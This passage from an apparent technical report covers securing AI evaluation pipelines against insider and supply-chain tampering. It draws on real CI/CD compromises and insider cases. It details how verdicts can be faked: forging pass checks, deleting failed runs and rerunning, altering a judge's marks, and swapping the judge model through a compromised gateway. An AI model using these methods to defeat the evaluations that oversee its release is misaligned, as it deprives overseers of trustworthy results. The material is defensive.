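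The fraud came to light in May 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards and other discrepancies in the records. Investigators still had to address whether the falsification was intentional. Thomas agreed that the alterations were in her handwriting but at first denied falsifying anything on purpose, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy’s Leading Supplier of High-Strength Submarine Steel Provided Subpar Metal*. The Pentagon's contract auditor, DCAA, examined both the manual cards and the entries in testing databases. If an evaluation team stores the judge's individual marks separately from the final count, its own investigators will also have two records to compare.

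Independent retesting would probably have exposed the fraud much earlier. If half the castings were substandard, retesting five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one. Retesting works much less well against an insider who cheats rarely. If only one result in 200 were false, five random retests would find a false one about 2.5% of the time. Spot checks on past verdicts could catch an engineer who routinely hides violations, but would probably miss one who did it once to get a late release out.

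### Two-person review

If the hypothetical company required a second engineer to approve configuration changes, nobody in the first three rows of the table could act alone. The repository administrator still could, unless changes to the review rules also needed approval from someone the administrator doesn't control. Even then, review can fail in three ways.

**Collusion** is easy if engineers choose their own reviewers, because an insider needs only one friend willing to approve the change. If the reviewer is chosen at random from five colleagues, the friend gets the change one time in five. But an engineer who can withdraw a change and submit it again has a 67% chance of drawing the friend within five attempts, so a resubmitted change should go back to the same reviewer.

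Rubber-stamping is probably more common, since it doesn't take a conspiracy. Suppose reviewers read one change in four carefully and catch 90% of the bad edits they read. They will catch about 22% overall, yet the repository will show two names on every change, as it would for a careful team. The company can make reviewing easier by applying each proposed configuration to the previous night's saved results. A reviewer might not question a line about refund promises, but would surely ask why it cuts the number of violations from 50 to 15. If the change is to the judge or prompt, the pipeline would have to grade the old conversations again, which costs money, but far less than a bad release would.

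Most companies also need an **emergency bypass**. If a provider withdraws the judge model overnight, the engineer on duty may have to switch to another one without waiting for a colleague. The bypass should expire after one run and alert somebody outside the team, and the release system should hold the resulting verdict until a second person has approved the change. An urgent release justifies a bypass less often than it might seem, because if the current chatbot is harming customers, the company can usually go back to an older version that has already passed.

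### Separating the release from the test

A second reviewer from the same team may have the same deadline and bonus. Separation of duties deals with this by giving control of the test to people who don't gain from a pass. At the invented company, the chatbot's engineers could still propose a suppression entry, since they know which findings are false alarms, but only someone outside the team could approve it. The release manager would have no say over the threshold.

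Bradken had to make a change of this kind when it paid $10.9 million in June 2020 to settle the government's civil claims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations*, the company agreed to create new positions for overseeing laboratory tests, a committee for audit and risk, and a laboratory information system with controls against fraud. These measures address the obvious weakness that the person responsible for the tests could change the results for decades without anyone checking.

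Separating people by their incentives does little to stop an insider who thinks the test is wrong. The judge in the foundry case called it "a crime of pride and ego" by someone who thought she knew better than those who set the standards. The xAI employee in February 2025 reportedly also meant to help. Such people need a legitimate way to challenge a test and get a written decision, and they should not be able to make the change themselves while they wait. A small company with nobody independent to ask could use an outside adviser for changes to the threshold and suppression list, and accept less protection for the rest.

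### Short-lived access and protected logs

The Beijing engineer used an account that should no longer have worked. His department had told staff three times in July and August 2024 to move their data to new servers, after which they would lose access to the old ones. On 3 September he logged in to the old servers with his existing password and started the deletion, which ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff stopped it.

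With short-lived access, engineers on the invented pipeline would request write access for a particular task and lose it after an hour. Fewer people could then change the configuration on any given night, and each request would leave a record with a reason. This wouldn't stop a malicious engineer whose job includes editing the file.

Logs are the main protection against people whose access is legitimate. The people they cover must not be able to reach them, so the company should immediately copy them to storage that a different team controls and where entries cannot be changed. Otherwise a repository administrator could turn off review, change the code and then delete the evidence. Signed records of each run make such changes easier to detect.

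But a log helps only if somebody reads it. If the former colleagues' account of the ByteDance case is right, the team spent months looking for technical faults before login records pointed to a person. An evaluation team could set a rule for when to check its logs, such as after any unexplained change in the count following a configuration edit. It should also limit who hears about an investigation, because the former colleagues say that Tian used what he learned in the meetings to adapt his attacks.

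### Whether the controls cost too much

Research teams often object that such controls slow them down and treat colleagues as suspects. The first complaint is justified if the company applies the controls to everything. Researchers may try dozens of judge prompts in a day. Requiring approval for each one would make this work impractical and encourage shared accounts and careless approvals, which weaken the controls.

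The invented company can avoid most of this by keeping two copies of the configuration. Anyone may edit the research copy, but the release system doesn't use verdicts from it. A change needs review only when someone wants to move it into the copy used for release decisions. If that happens four times a week and each review takes 15 minutes, the team spends an hour a week on reviews. Waiting for a reviewer may delay the team more than the review itself, so the company should name a reviewer for each day and set a time limit for answers.

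The complaint about distrust is harder to answer with numbers. The former colleagues at ByteDance say they opened their investigation to everyone concerned because they trusted one another, and that kind of trust is worth keeping. Controls are less insulting when they apply to everyone, including the head of the team. They also protect honest engineers. If someone uses an engineer's stolen login to make a bad edit, the engineer can defend themselves more easily when a second person had to approve the edit and a separate log shows where the login came from. Tian says that colleagues had complained to the team's leader about the other intern without result. That is his account alone, but a manager who deals with such complaints early may remove a motive that no review rule can address.

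### Executives who can order an exception

An executive who wants a release can get a threshold changed without having access to the pipeline. The engineer who edits the threshold, the colleague who approves the edit and the person who keeps the logs may all depend on that executive for their jobs. In that case, both people in a two-person review are carrying out the executive's decision, and the review is not an independent check.

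Companies can't reasonably forbid all exceptions, because executives are responsible for weighing risks and sometimes have good reasons to release a system that failed a test. The verdict in the report should stay "fail", and a separate release record should name the executive who overrode it, the reason and the date on which the exception ends. Unlike a recorded exception, an order to raise the threshold for one night compromises QA integrity, so staff need a written right to refuse that order and someone outside the executive's control to report it to, such as a board committee.

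A record of who made each change can also show that an executive was not involved. After the February change to Grok, Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved at any point, but outsiders had no way to verify this.

Executives may also hide a problem after somebody else has found it. The Department of Justice found no evidence that Bradken's management knew of the false results before May 2017. The company then disclosed the discrepancies to the Navy, but went on to make misleading statements suggesting that they were not the result of fraud. It later admitted that these statements had hindered the Navy's investigation. The invented company could guard against this by automatically sending each night's evidence to its external auditor, before anyone knows whether the result is embarrassing. A chief executive could still stop the transfers or dismiss the auditor, but the auditor would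 notice.

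## How a compromise of CI/CD reaches the evaluation

An outsider can gain much of an insider's power over an evaluation by running code in the company's CI/CD jobs. In the invented pipeline, the nightly job starts unattended, holds credentials for the conversation log, the judge and the state file, and sends the verdict that decides whether a release goes ahead.

### What gives a CI/CD job its power

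The workflow file lists the commands a job runs. These usually include scripts from the same repository and "actions", which are ready-made steps that other people publish. One line in the file can add an action, whose code then runs on the same machine as the company's own code.

The event that starts a workflow, such as a push of new code or a pull request (a proposed change), also affects the job's rights. Strangers can propose changes to a public GitHub project from a fork, their own copy of it. A job started by the event `pull_request` tests such a proposal without access to the project's secrets, but one started by `pull_request_target` runs in the context of the original project and can read them. This is safe if the job only labels the proposal, but dangerous if it runs the stranger's code. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories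 would block this event unless their owners allow it. The change doesn't apply to private repositories, where most companies would keep an evaluation pipeline.

The runner executes all steps of a job on one machine, so a program that one step installs can often access what later steps use. The platform also gives the job its secrets, including a token for the repository. Many jobs obtain further credentials through OpenID Connect (OIDC), in which the platform confirms the job's identity to a cloud provider, which then issues a temporary credential. To save time, a cache keeps downloaded packages between runs, which makes it part of an evaluation pipeline's state.

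When a job ends, the platform attaches a pass-or-fail status check to the version of the code that the job tested. A repository can block a change from being merged until certain checks have passed. The invented pipeline likewise blocks a release until the verdict is a pass.

### Poisoned pipelines and weak flow control

OWASP's *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks*, first released in 2022, draws on reviews of hundreds of CI/CD set-ups. Of the ten risks, poisoned pipeline execution, weak flow control and poor logging bear most directly on an evaluation's verdict.

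Poisoned pipeline execution means getting a pipeline to run an attacker's commands. MITRE ATT&CK's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes a direct and an indirect form. In the direct form, the attacker edits the workflow file. Palo Alto Networks' *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* explains that this works when the file is stored with the code, because the author of the code then also controls the build. In the indirect form, the attacker instead edits something the workflow file calls, such as a script or a test. Strangers can sometimes do either through a pull request from a fork.

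The invented company requires a second engineer to approve changes to the workflow file, but this rule protects only the main branch, the official version of the code. Someone with write access can push a new branch with a different workflow file, and the push can start the job before anyone reviews the change. The indirect form may work even on the main branch if the evaluation tool, like Promptfoo, runs scripts named in the unreviewed configuration.

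Flow control is weak if one person or program with access to part of a pipeline can push something through to the end without further approval. In one example from Palo Alto Networks' *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* (2023), an attacker uploads a file that looks like the build system's own output, and the next stage accepts it. An attacker with a stolen verdict token could post a pass in the same way. Palo Alto Networks recommends preventing accounts that can push unreviewed code from starting a deployment. At the invented company, every engineer can edit the configuration without review, so none of them should be able to start the run that decides a release. GitHub's March 2026 security roadmap includes rules that let an organisation specify who may start a workflow and which events may trigger it.

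### The wfx-loot campaign

On 10 November 2026 an attacker began using stolen GitHub credentials to put a credential-stealing script into other people's projects. Aikido, a security company, named the campaign wfx-loot after the attacker's labels. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*, Aikido counted 4,837 stolen accounts and 61,764 repositories that the attacker probed. In 10,431 cases the account's owner could write to the repository as a collaborator or organisation member rather than as its owner. A stolen token from anyone with write access to a company's repositories can therefore expose the company.

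The attack had five steps:

1. The attacker opened a harmless pull request, titled "docs: dependency audit notes", to find out whether the token could write to the repository.
2. If it could, the attacker added a script of about 1,500 lines, usually by editing an existing workflow.
3. The attacker reversed the edit within about a minute.
4. On the runner, the script collected passwords, keys and tokens, including keys for AI services, and sent them to the attacker.
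5. The attacker deleted the record of the run and its logs.

Another security company, SafeDep, had found 8,093 repositories with malicious changes by the early hours of 12 November (*Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев*, 2026). In 7,309 cases, the attacker had edited an existing workflow. In another 771, the attacker had set the script to run whenever someone installed the project's packages, so it could also reach developers' computers. SafeDep checked only the main branches of public projects, so the total may be higher.

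The script ran in only some of the repositories it reached. Aikido first confirmed runs in 1,806 repositories, and TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* gives 1,835. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later reported about 1,970. These counts cover only what researchers could see in public.

The campaign also used indirect poisoning. In a repository belonging to Nextcloud, a maker of file-sharing software, the attacker added the code to `update.sh`, a script that the workflow already ran. A reviewer who read only the workflow file would have missed the change.

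Replacing the stolen tokens did not always end the attacker's access. The script used cloud credentials to create long-lived keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and changed an access rule to admit any AWS account. In Microsoft's cloud, Azure, it registered new identities that would still work after the victim had replaced every token.

The script also forged passing status checks, so its changes got past rules that require tests to pass before a merge. Afterwards, often the only sign in the run history was a skipped run number. The commit history showed more, because it keeps both an edit and its reversal. Cybernews reports that a search of GitHub returned over 28,000 commits with a message that the attacker used. Few repository owners seem to have looked, since 92% of the pull requests from the first step were still open.

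### What forged checks and missing logs mean for a verdict

A merge rule checks only the name and result of a check, not the test behind it, so anyone who can post the result can fake a pass without tampering with the test. The forged checks in wfx-loot are the closest documented parallel to an outsider faking a pass in an AI evaluation, since they made software accept a pass that no test had produced. But they involved ordinary software, and the attacker wanted credentials. News reports on the campaign give no count of the forged checks and mention no falsified AI evaluation.

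A false pass on ordinary code usually leaves the bad change in the repository, where engineers can test it again. An evaluation produces only a verdict and the evidence for it. If an intruder forges the verdict and deletes the evidence, a company can retest the chatbot on new conversations, but the new result won't show what the first test would have found. The invented company's database keeps the old conversations, so it can grade them again if it also knows which ones the run sampled and which configuration applied.

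An intruder who can start and delete runs may not need to forge anything, because a chatbot with a violation rate of 1.25% passes about 18% of the time. If the intruder deletes each failed run, resets the marker in the state file, and runs the evaluation again with a new sample, the chance of at least one pass in 12 runs is about 91%. The surviving run would be genuine, with the approved configuration and correct marks, so an auditor who examined only that run would find nothing wrong.

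Deleting the runs would leave gaps in the run numbers, and the judge's provider would still bill for as many as 24,000 gradings instead of 2,000. The release system could hold any release that follows a gap until someone explains the missing runs. To avoid false alarms, the company would have to stop engineers from deleting failed runs to tidy up.

The earlier Gheist campaign, which the security company Wiz tracked from September 2026, shows which records are likely to survive when an attacker deletes workflow runs. The attacker used over 850 stolen accounts to plant more than 13,500 branches, each containing a workflow that printed the repository's secrets into its own log. The attacker downloaded the log and deleted the run seconds later. According to Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026), GitHub's audit logs still recorded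 the runs and their deletion, and the cloud provider's log recorded the jobs' use of cloud roles. An evaluation team should therefore collect both kinds of log and not rely on the run history.

Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that the hold stopped every public Gheist run Wiz examined. It did not stop wfx-loot in the public repositories where Aikido confirmed runs. The hold doesn't cover private repositories, and Gheist's workflows ran there.

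### Trusted names, tags, caches and cloud roles

Attackers don't always need to hide a change if it looks like it belongs there. On 8 October 2026, two GitHub accounts added a workflow called `security-audit.yml` to the repositories they could write to. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the workflow sent the repositories' credentials to an outside server and performed no security checks. It also searched their whole history for credentials that developers had since deleted. The security company Socket found the file in tens of thousands of repositories, and the next day it was still on the main branches of those that Socket examined.

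This was a new wave of GhostAction, a campaign that GitGuardian had found in 817 repositories in September 2025. The same disguise would work well in an evaluation repository, because reviewers expect files with "audit" or "check" in their names. Stolen access can also lead to more than one attack. Accounts affected by the October wave were about 1,000 times more likely than others to appear in wfx-loot, although Aikido thinks different people ran the two campaigns.

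In May 2026 another attacker changed what workflows ran without editing the workflow files. Workflows usually refer to an action by a tag, a version label such as "v3" that the action's owner can move. According to *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised* (Sharma, 2026), the attacker moved all 53 tags of one popular action to malicious code in just over three minutes, and all 15 tags of a second action in 39 seconds. Every workflow that used one of these tags ran the malicious code the next time it started. Only workflows that named a trustworthy version by its full commit hash were safe.

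GitHub disabled both repositories that day. They became accessible again on 16 September with the malicious tags still in place, according to SC Media's *Compromised GitHub Actions re-enabled, posing supply chain risks*. GitHub later disabled them a second time. Many of the affected workflows run daily, so they probably ran the malicious code within a day of its return. A nightly evaluation that used either action by tag would have done the same, without any change to its own repository.

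The attack on TanStack, a family of widely used programming libraries, went through a cache. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the sequence for 11 May 2026:

1. A stranger opened a pull request from a fork. A workflow that measured the size of the software started through `pull_request_target` and ran the stranger's code.
2. The workflow's author had meant to give that job read-only rights. But saving a cache uses a separate internal token, so the job could still write to the cache that the release workflow shared.
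3. At 11:29 the job saved a poisoned cache. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it.
4. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated change. The release workflow loaded the cache and ran the attacker's program, which took a short-lived publishing token from the runner's memory.
5. Between 19:20 and 19:26 the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

Both release runs failed their tests, so the platform skipped the official publishing step. The attacker's program published the packages anyway, because it ran on the same machine and could use the same token. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* notes that the packages carried TanStack's genuine identity although nobody had altered the publishing workflow. Similarly, an evaluation job that fails a chatbot could still send a pass if hostile code in the job can use the token that submits the verdict.

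TanStack had no alert for the attack and learned of it from an outside researcher about 20 minutes after the malicious code was published. According to the postmortem, the team was lucky that the code broke the tests, because a quieter attack could have lasted hours longer. A private evaluation pipeline can't rely on outside researchers to catch an attack, because none are watching its verdicts.

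The malicious packages then stole credentials from people who installed them. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attack affected two employees' devices and that the attackers took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI found no changes to its software. The company was rolling out new protections, but those two devices had not yet received the settings that would have blocked the download.

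Grafana Labs, whose products include the online evaluations described earlier, replaced many of its tokens after the attack but missed one. Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the attackers used that token to copy the company's code and then demanded money. They seem to have wanted a ransom, and according to Grafana Labs, outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code delivered to users.

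In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of the package for nx, a popular build tool. At one company, an update to the nx plugin in an employee's code editor ran code that stole the employee's GitHub token. According to The Hacker News, which cites a report by Google, the thief used the token two days later to extract more secrets from the company's CI/CD system. One of these gave access to a cloud deployment role that could create new roles. The thief used it to create an administrator role, gaining full control of the company's AWS account within 72 hours of the first theft, then copied files and destroyed production systems. In the invented pipeline, a thief with that much control would have the powers of a storage administrator, who can rewrite both the state file and the saved evidence.

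### What an intruder could change in the invented pipeline

Suppose an intruder has stolen an engineer's GitHub token, as in wfx-loot, and has run code that copied the nightly job's secrets.

| Target | Possible change | What the team sees the next morning | Trace elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Suppress refund promises just before the run, then reverse the edit | The approved settings | Two edits in the code history, under the engineer's name |
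| State | Move the marker so that the run samples about 100 conversations | A normal marker, which the run has just saved | An extra write in the storage log, and an unusually small bill from the judge's provider |
| Results | Change some of the judge's marks before the program counts them | A low count, with evidence that matches it | Different marks when somebody grades the same conversations again |
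| Reporting | Post a pass without running the evaluation | A pass | No run to go with it, and no bill for that night |

An intruder needs to change the configuration only while the runner fetches the file, because the job keeps using its copy after the intruder restores the original. If the change is in place for a minute and someone checks the settings once an hour, the chance of seeing it is about 1 in 60. The current configuration may therefore differ from the one an earlier run used, so the team has to look through the history or record which version the run used.

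Altered marks are the hardest change to find because the saved evidence matches the verdict. If an intruder turns 35 of the bad chatbot's 50 violations into passes, 1.75% of the sampled conversations have a false mark. A person who rereads 50 randomly chosen conversations from that night has a 59% chance of finding at least one false mark, and rereading 200 raises the chance to 97%. A single disagreement could be an ordinary error by the judge, so the team would need to grade the conversation again with the approved judge and prompt.

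An outsider's initial lack of knowledge does little to protect the pipeline. The wfx-loot script copied each repository's contents, its last 100 changes and its recent workflow outputs. In the invented pipeline, the copy would include the threshold, the judge's prompt and the suppression list. The intruder could study these and come back while the access still worked.

### Defences and what each fails to stop

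Pinning an action to the full hash of a known good version would have protected a workflow from the moved tags in both May and September. It doesn't help if an engineer pins a malicious version by mistake. According to The Hacker News, the moved tags pointed to "imposter commits", which appear to belong to the original project but can exist only in an attacker's fork. An engineer who updates a pin should therefore check that the new version is in the project's official history. Pinning also fails if an intruder can edit the workflow file itself, as in wfx-loot.

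Waiting before using new code also gives partial protection. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends a delay of at least three hours for new packages, according to TechRadar's *CISA warns that Nx Console and GitHub repositories abused*. TanStack marked all its malicious versions as unsafe within about two hours. But a delay would not have stopped the actions that returned in September, because their malicious code was already four months old.

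A company should also run untrusted code on a separate runner without secrets. Advice Openwall published in March 2026 recommends separating test workflows from release workflows and making the job's token read-only by default. The invented company could split its nightly job in two. The first job would install packages, call the judge and count violations. The second would run only a short, reviewed program that checks the count and posts the verdict. Hostile code in the first job could not use the verdict token, but it could still pass a false count to the second.

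Separate jobs aren't isolated from each other if they share a cache. The attack on TanStack spread from one workflow to another through a shared cache. A release job should install its packages afresh. An extra four minutes would hardly be noticed in a nightly run, but a team that tests hundreds of changes a day may want to keep caches for everything except the runs that decide a release. A fresh download can still contain a malicious package. The state file also still links runs, so the program has to check the file's values.

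Short-lived credentials limit later misuse, but hostile code can still use them while the job is running. The attacker at TanStack stole the publishing token "at the exact moment it was created", according to a company statement quoted by The Hacker News. In the nx theft, the intruder used temporary credentials to create a permanent administrator. A credential's rights therefore matter as much as its lifetime. The nightly job needs to read conversations, call the judge and write one state file, so its cloud role should not be able to create other roles or keys.

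GitHub lets a repository accept a required check only from a chosen app. This stops someone who has only an engineer's token from posting a forged result directly. It doesn't stop a malicious workflow in the same repository, because that workflow's checks come from the same app as the genuine ones, GitHub Actions.

The invented company could also send every verdict, with its evidence, to a store where the job can add records but not change or delete them. The job would write one record when it starts and another when it ends, so a deleted run would still be visible. The release system would read verdicts only from this store, and would block a release if evidence was missing or if several runs had tested the same candidate without an explanation. The store should be in a separate cloud account, since an intruder with full control of the main one, as in the nx theft, could otherwise erase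 it. The store protects a verdict only after the job has written it, so if hostile code changes the count first, the store will keep a false pass.

After a break-in, the company should replace its tokens and regrade the affected nights' conversations on a clean machine. It should also list every identity and access rule that can reach the state file, the evidence and the verdict store, and remove any it did not create. Otherwise, an intruder who had registered an extra cloud identity, as the wfx-loot script did, could move the marker again the following night.

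## Supply-chain attacks that reach configuration through third parties

The invented company writes its own configuration file, but its nightly run also uses values set by package maintainers, the judge's provider and other outsiders. Any of them, or anyone who steals their credentials, can influence the verdict without access to the company's repository.

### Settings that come from outside

The table lists seven such settings. In it, a chat template is the pattern that turns a conversation into the single text an open model reads, and a container image is a package of all the programs and files a job needs.

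| Setting | Who can change it | What a change could do | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package defaults | The package's maintainers | Count an unreadable reply from the judge as "no violation" | A review of each new version before the job uses it |
| Judge-model name | The provider | Put a different model behind the same name | Regrading conversations with known answers |
| Hosted prompt | The prompt service and everyone with editing rights there | Redefine a violation | A saved copy of the prompt that each run received |
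| Dataset version | The dataset's publisher | Replace hard questions or change expected answers | A hash of the dataset |
| Chat template | Whoever publishes the model's files | Drop or add an instruction before the model reads the text | A hash of the template |
| Container image | The image's publisher | Replace any program in the job | A hash of the image |
| Shared configuration template | Another team or a vendor | Raise a threshold or add a suppression entry | A saved copy of the final, combined settings |

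None of these changes would appear in the company's repository history, and the nightly run would produce a verdict as usual. The invented pipeline already depends on package defaults and the name of its judge. It could easily come to depend on the others too, for example if the team moved the judge's prompt to a hosted service so that non-programmers could edit it.

A package update can change the requests sent to a model while the answers still look normal. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, gives programs a single way to call models from many AI providers. LiteLLM (2026) reports that two versions released in July 2026 moved some instructions to a different place in requests from Claude Code, a coding tool, to Amazon's Bedrock service. The requests still succeeded and the answers were correct, but the change stopped the provider from reusing much of its earlier work, and the affected teams'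 daily spending doubled or tripled. This was an accident and distorted no evaluation, but a gateway in front of a judge could also rearrange the judge's instructions without causing visible errors.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In March 2026 attackers worked their way from one widely used tool to another. The first was Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities. Many CI/CD jobs run it through an action called trivy-action, and another action, setup-trivy, installs it. The second tool was LiteLLM, which programmers install from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) give most of the sequence:

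1. In late February attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub workflows and took a privileged token.
2. On 1 March Trivy's maintainers disclosed the theft and replaced their credentials, but some of the old ones still worked.
3. On 19 March the attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags, and all seven of setup-trivy's, to code that stole credentials. They also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.
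4. During the next five days they obtained credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.
5. On 24 March they published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 soon afterwards.
6. PyPI blocked both versions the same day.

The malicious action stole credentials first and then ran the normal scan, so its users saw the output they expected. LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran its malicious code when a program loaded the gateway. Version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started on the machine, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

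Accounts of the attack differ on several details, including the number of tags affected. The maintainers' advisory in GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) gives 76 of 77, whereas Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* gives 75 of 76. This discrepancy makes no practical difference, since both counts leave only one tag unaffected.

All of LiteLLM's jobs ran on CircleCI, according to *Security Townhall Updates* by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* says instead that the compromise of Trivy in GitHub Actions, a different CI/CD service, gave the attackers the means to publish LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff's account of which service the company used is the better one, given their roles. They blame an environment shared by all steps, the long-lived publishing credentials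 it held, and a scanning job that did not pin Trivy.

Even so, the link between the two attacks is likely but not proven. Boost Security sampled the scanning job's logs from 19 to 24 March and found the clean version of Trivy, 0.69.3, each time. LiteLLM also didn't use trivy-action. The malicious scanner may have run in another job or on a developer's computer. The scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets, including keys for Braintrust and other AI evaluation services.

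The victims included Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Some companies may not have known they used LiteLLM, because other packages install it automatically. According to Trend Micro, MLflow and Arize Phoenix, which both offer evaluation tools, were among the projects that moved to exclude the malicious versions that day.

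### The second attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images, a private repository for releases and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. But on 21 October 2026, attackers used that process to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which summarises LiteLLM's final analysis, traces the attack to a configuration file containing a master key, which someone had put in a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to reach an internal system and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The attacker then obtained two engineers' tokens. Earlier in the week of the malicious release,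 LiteLLM had relaxed its rules so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker used one stolen token for each step.

The attacker also changed the release process to fetch its code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm (without the hyphen). As a result, the genuine release system signed malicious software. The change closely resembles SLSA's example of an attacker who adds a second source to a list of approved ones.

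### The replacement of guardrails-ai

The guardrails-ai package is even closer to evaluation, because programmers use it to check the outputs of AI models. An attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026. Researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI blocked the package, according to GitHub's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026).

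The security company Gurucul, citing the project's advisory, says the attack began with an employee's stolen GitHub token. The attacker reportedly used the token to start workflows in several of the project's repositories, which exposed the credentials for publishing the package. GitHub's summary doesn't cover how the attacker got in, so this account relies on Gurucul's reading of the advisory.

The malicious version of guardrails-ai stole credentials and tried to spread to every package its victim could publish, according to *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV. It was part of the same campaign as the attack on TanStack. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) found that the campaign also pushed poisoned configuration files into repositories, including settings for Claude Code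 and the code editor VS Code. The attackers were therefore willing to edit configuration, but these files were settings for programming tools and had nothing to do with grading.

The maintainers of guardrails-ai found no sign in their logs that anyone had taken users' data through their systems. This is only weak evidence that no data was stolen, because the malicious code ran on users' machines and could send data elsewhere.

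### What the attackers did and what they could have done

The incident reports describe theft, and none describes a changed grade. The last column of this table is an inference from the access the attackers had.

| Replaced software | What the attackers did | What the same access would have allowed (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy and its actions | Stole credentials, then let the scan finish | Report no vulnerabilities in software that had some |
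| LiteLLM | Stole credentials from machines that installed it | Change what the judge reads, or change its marks on the way back |
| guardrails-ai | Stole credentials and tried to spread | Approve outputs that the checks should have rejected |

The inference is strongest for LiteLLM. If the invented pipeline called its judge through the gateway, every conversation and mark would pass through LiteLLM's code, and a malicious version could change the marks before the pipeline counted them.

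The October malware also tried to read stored credentials and model settings from companies' LiteLLM databases, according to Help Net Security. A gateway like LiteLLM uses those settings to choose which model receives a request. An attacker who could also change them could connect the name "judge" to a weaker model without editing the evaluation's configuration.

Some of the attackers disabled checks to publish their malware. In the Trivy attack, they added an option that made the release tool skip its validation of the finished program. The person who approves an evaluation's configuration should look for options that skip steps, since they can do more damage than a changed threshold.

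Still, a mass attack on grading would be harder than mass credential theft, because every company writes its own judge prompt and records scores in its own way.

But an attack on grading could last longer. Trend Micro says that the March malware was discovered by accident, because a bug made it start so many processes that machines crashed. LiteLLM told users to look for a leftover file and for traffic to two unfamiliar internet addresses, but code that only changed marks would need neither. An evaluation team should therefore regrade the conversations from any night on which its job used one of the malicious versions, as it would after any other break-in.

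### Pinning and its limits

Pinning a dependency means naming it by a hash of its exact content, so moving a label has no effect. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected by the March attack because its build specified fixed versions of its dependencies. Trivy users who named images by hash were also safe.

Pinning to a version tag gives less protection than pinning to a commit hash when someone can move the tag. GitHub's immutable releases feature is meant to prevent such changes, and according to the maintainers' advisory, it protected trivy-action's tag 0.35.0. Aqua Security suggests another possible explanation, that the tag already pointed to the code on which the attackers based their malicious versions. It also found "Immutable" badges beside the poisoned tags, perhaps because the attackers had locked their own changes. Aqua Security therefore recommends relying only on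 the full commit hash.

A hash covers only the content it was computed from, so anything that content fetches later can still change unless it is pinned too. A company that had pinned trivy-action to a version from before 9 April 2025 got a clean action, but that action could then fetch and run the malicious setup-trivy because it referred to setup-trivy by a movable tag. The invented company should also pin everything that its packages and actions install in turn. A tool can list these dependencies, but someone has to check the list when it changes.

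### Waiting for others to find the problem

A company can also refuse new versions until they have been public for some time. The next table gives the estimated probability that a daily job that always takes the newest version would have picked up each malicious item. The estimates assume that the job's start time was unrelated to the attack.

| Malicious item | Time available | Chance for one daily job | Would waiting a day have helped? |
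|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3% to 13% | Yes |
| guardrails-ai 0.10.1 | About 2 hours | 8% | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 1 hour 44 minutes | 7% | Yes |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 14% | Yes |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | About 10 hours | 41% | Yes |
| trivy-action's moved tags | About 12 hours | 50% | No |

The first row has a range because LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, while Trend Micro says three hours. The longer estimate is safer to plan with because LiteLLM also warns anyone who installed the package without a fixed version before 16:00 UTC.

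A waiting period would not have protected against the moved tags, because their version numbers were old. The attackers also copied the author names and dates from the original changes, so code from March 2026 could appear to date from 2021. A waiting period therefore has to be combined with pinning.

Waiting also depends on somebody else installing or inspecting the new version and warning others. In March the attackers tried to suppress that warning. A researcher reported the malicious package on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC, and an hour later the attackers closed the report from a maintainer's account. Boost Security found that 293 of the 334 comments on the report were meaningless, which made the real discussion hard to find. A team that waits should follow at least one source of warnings that the project's maintainers don't control.

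### Delaying malware also delays security fixes

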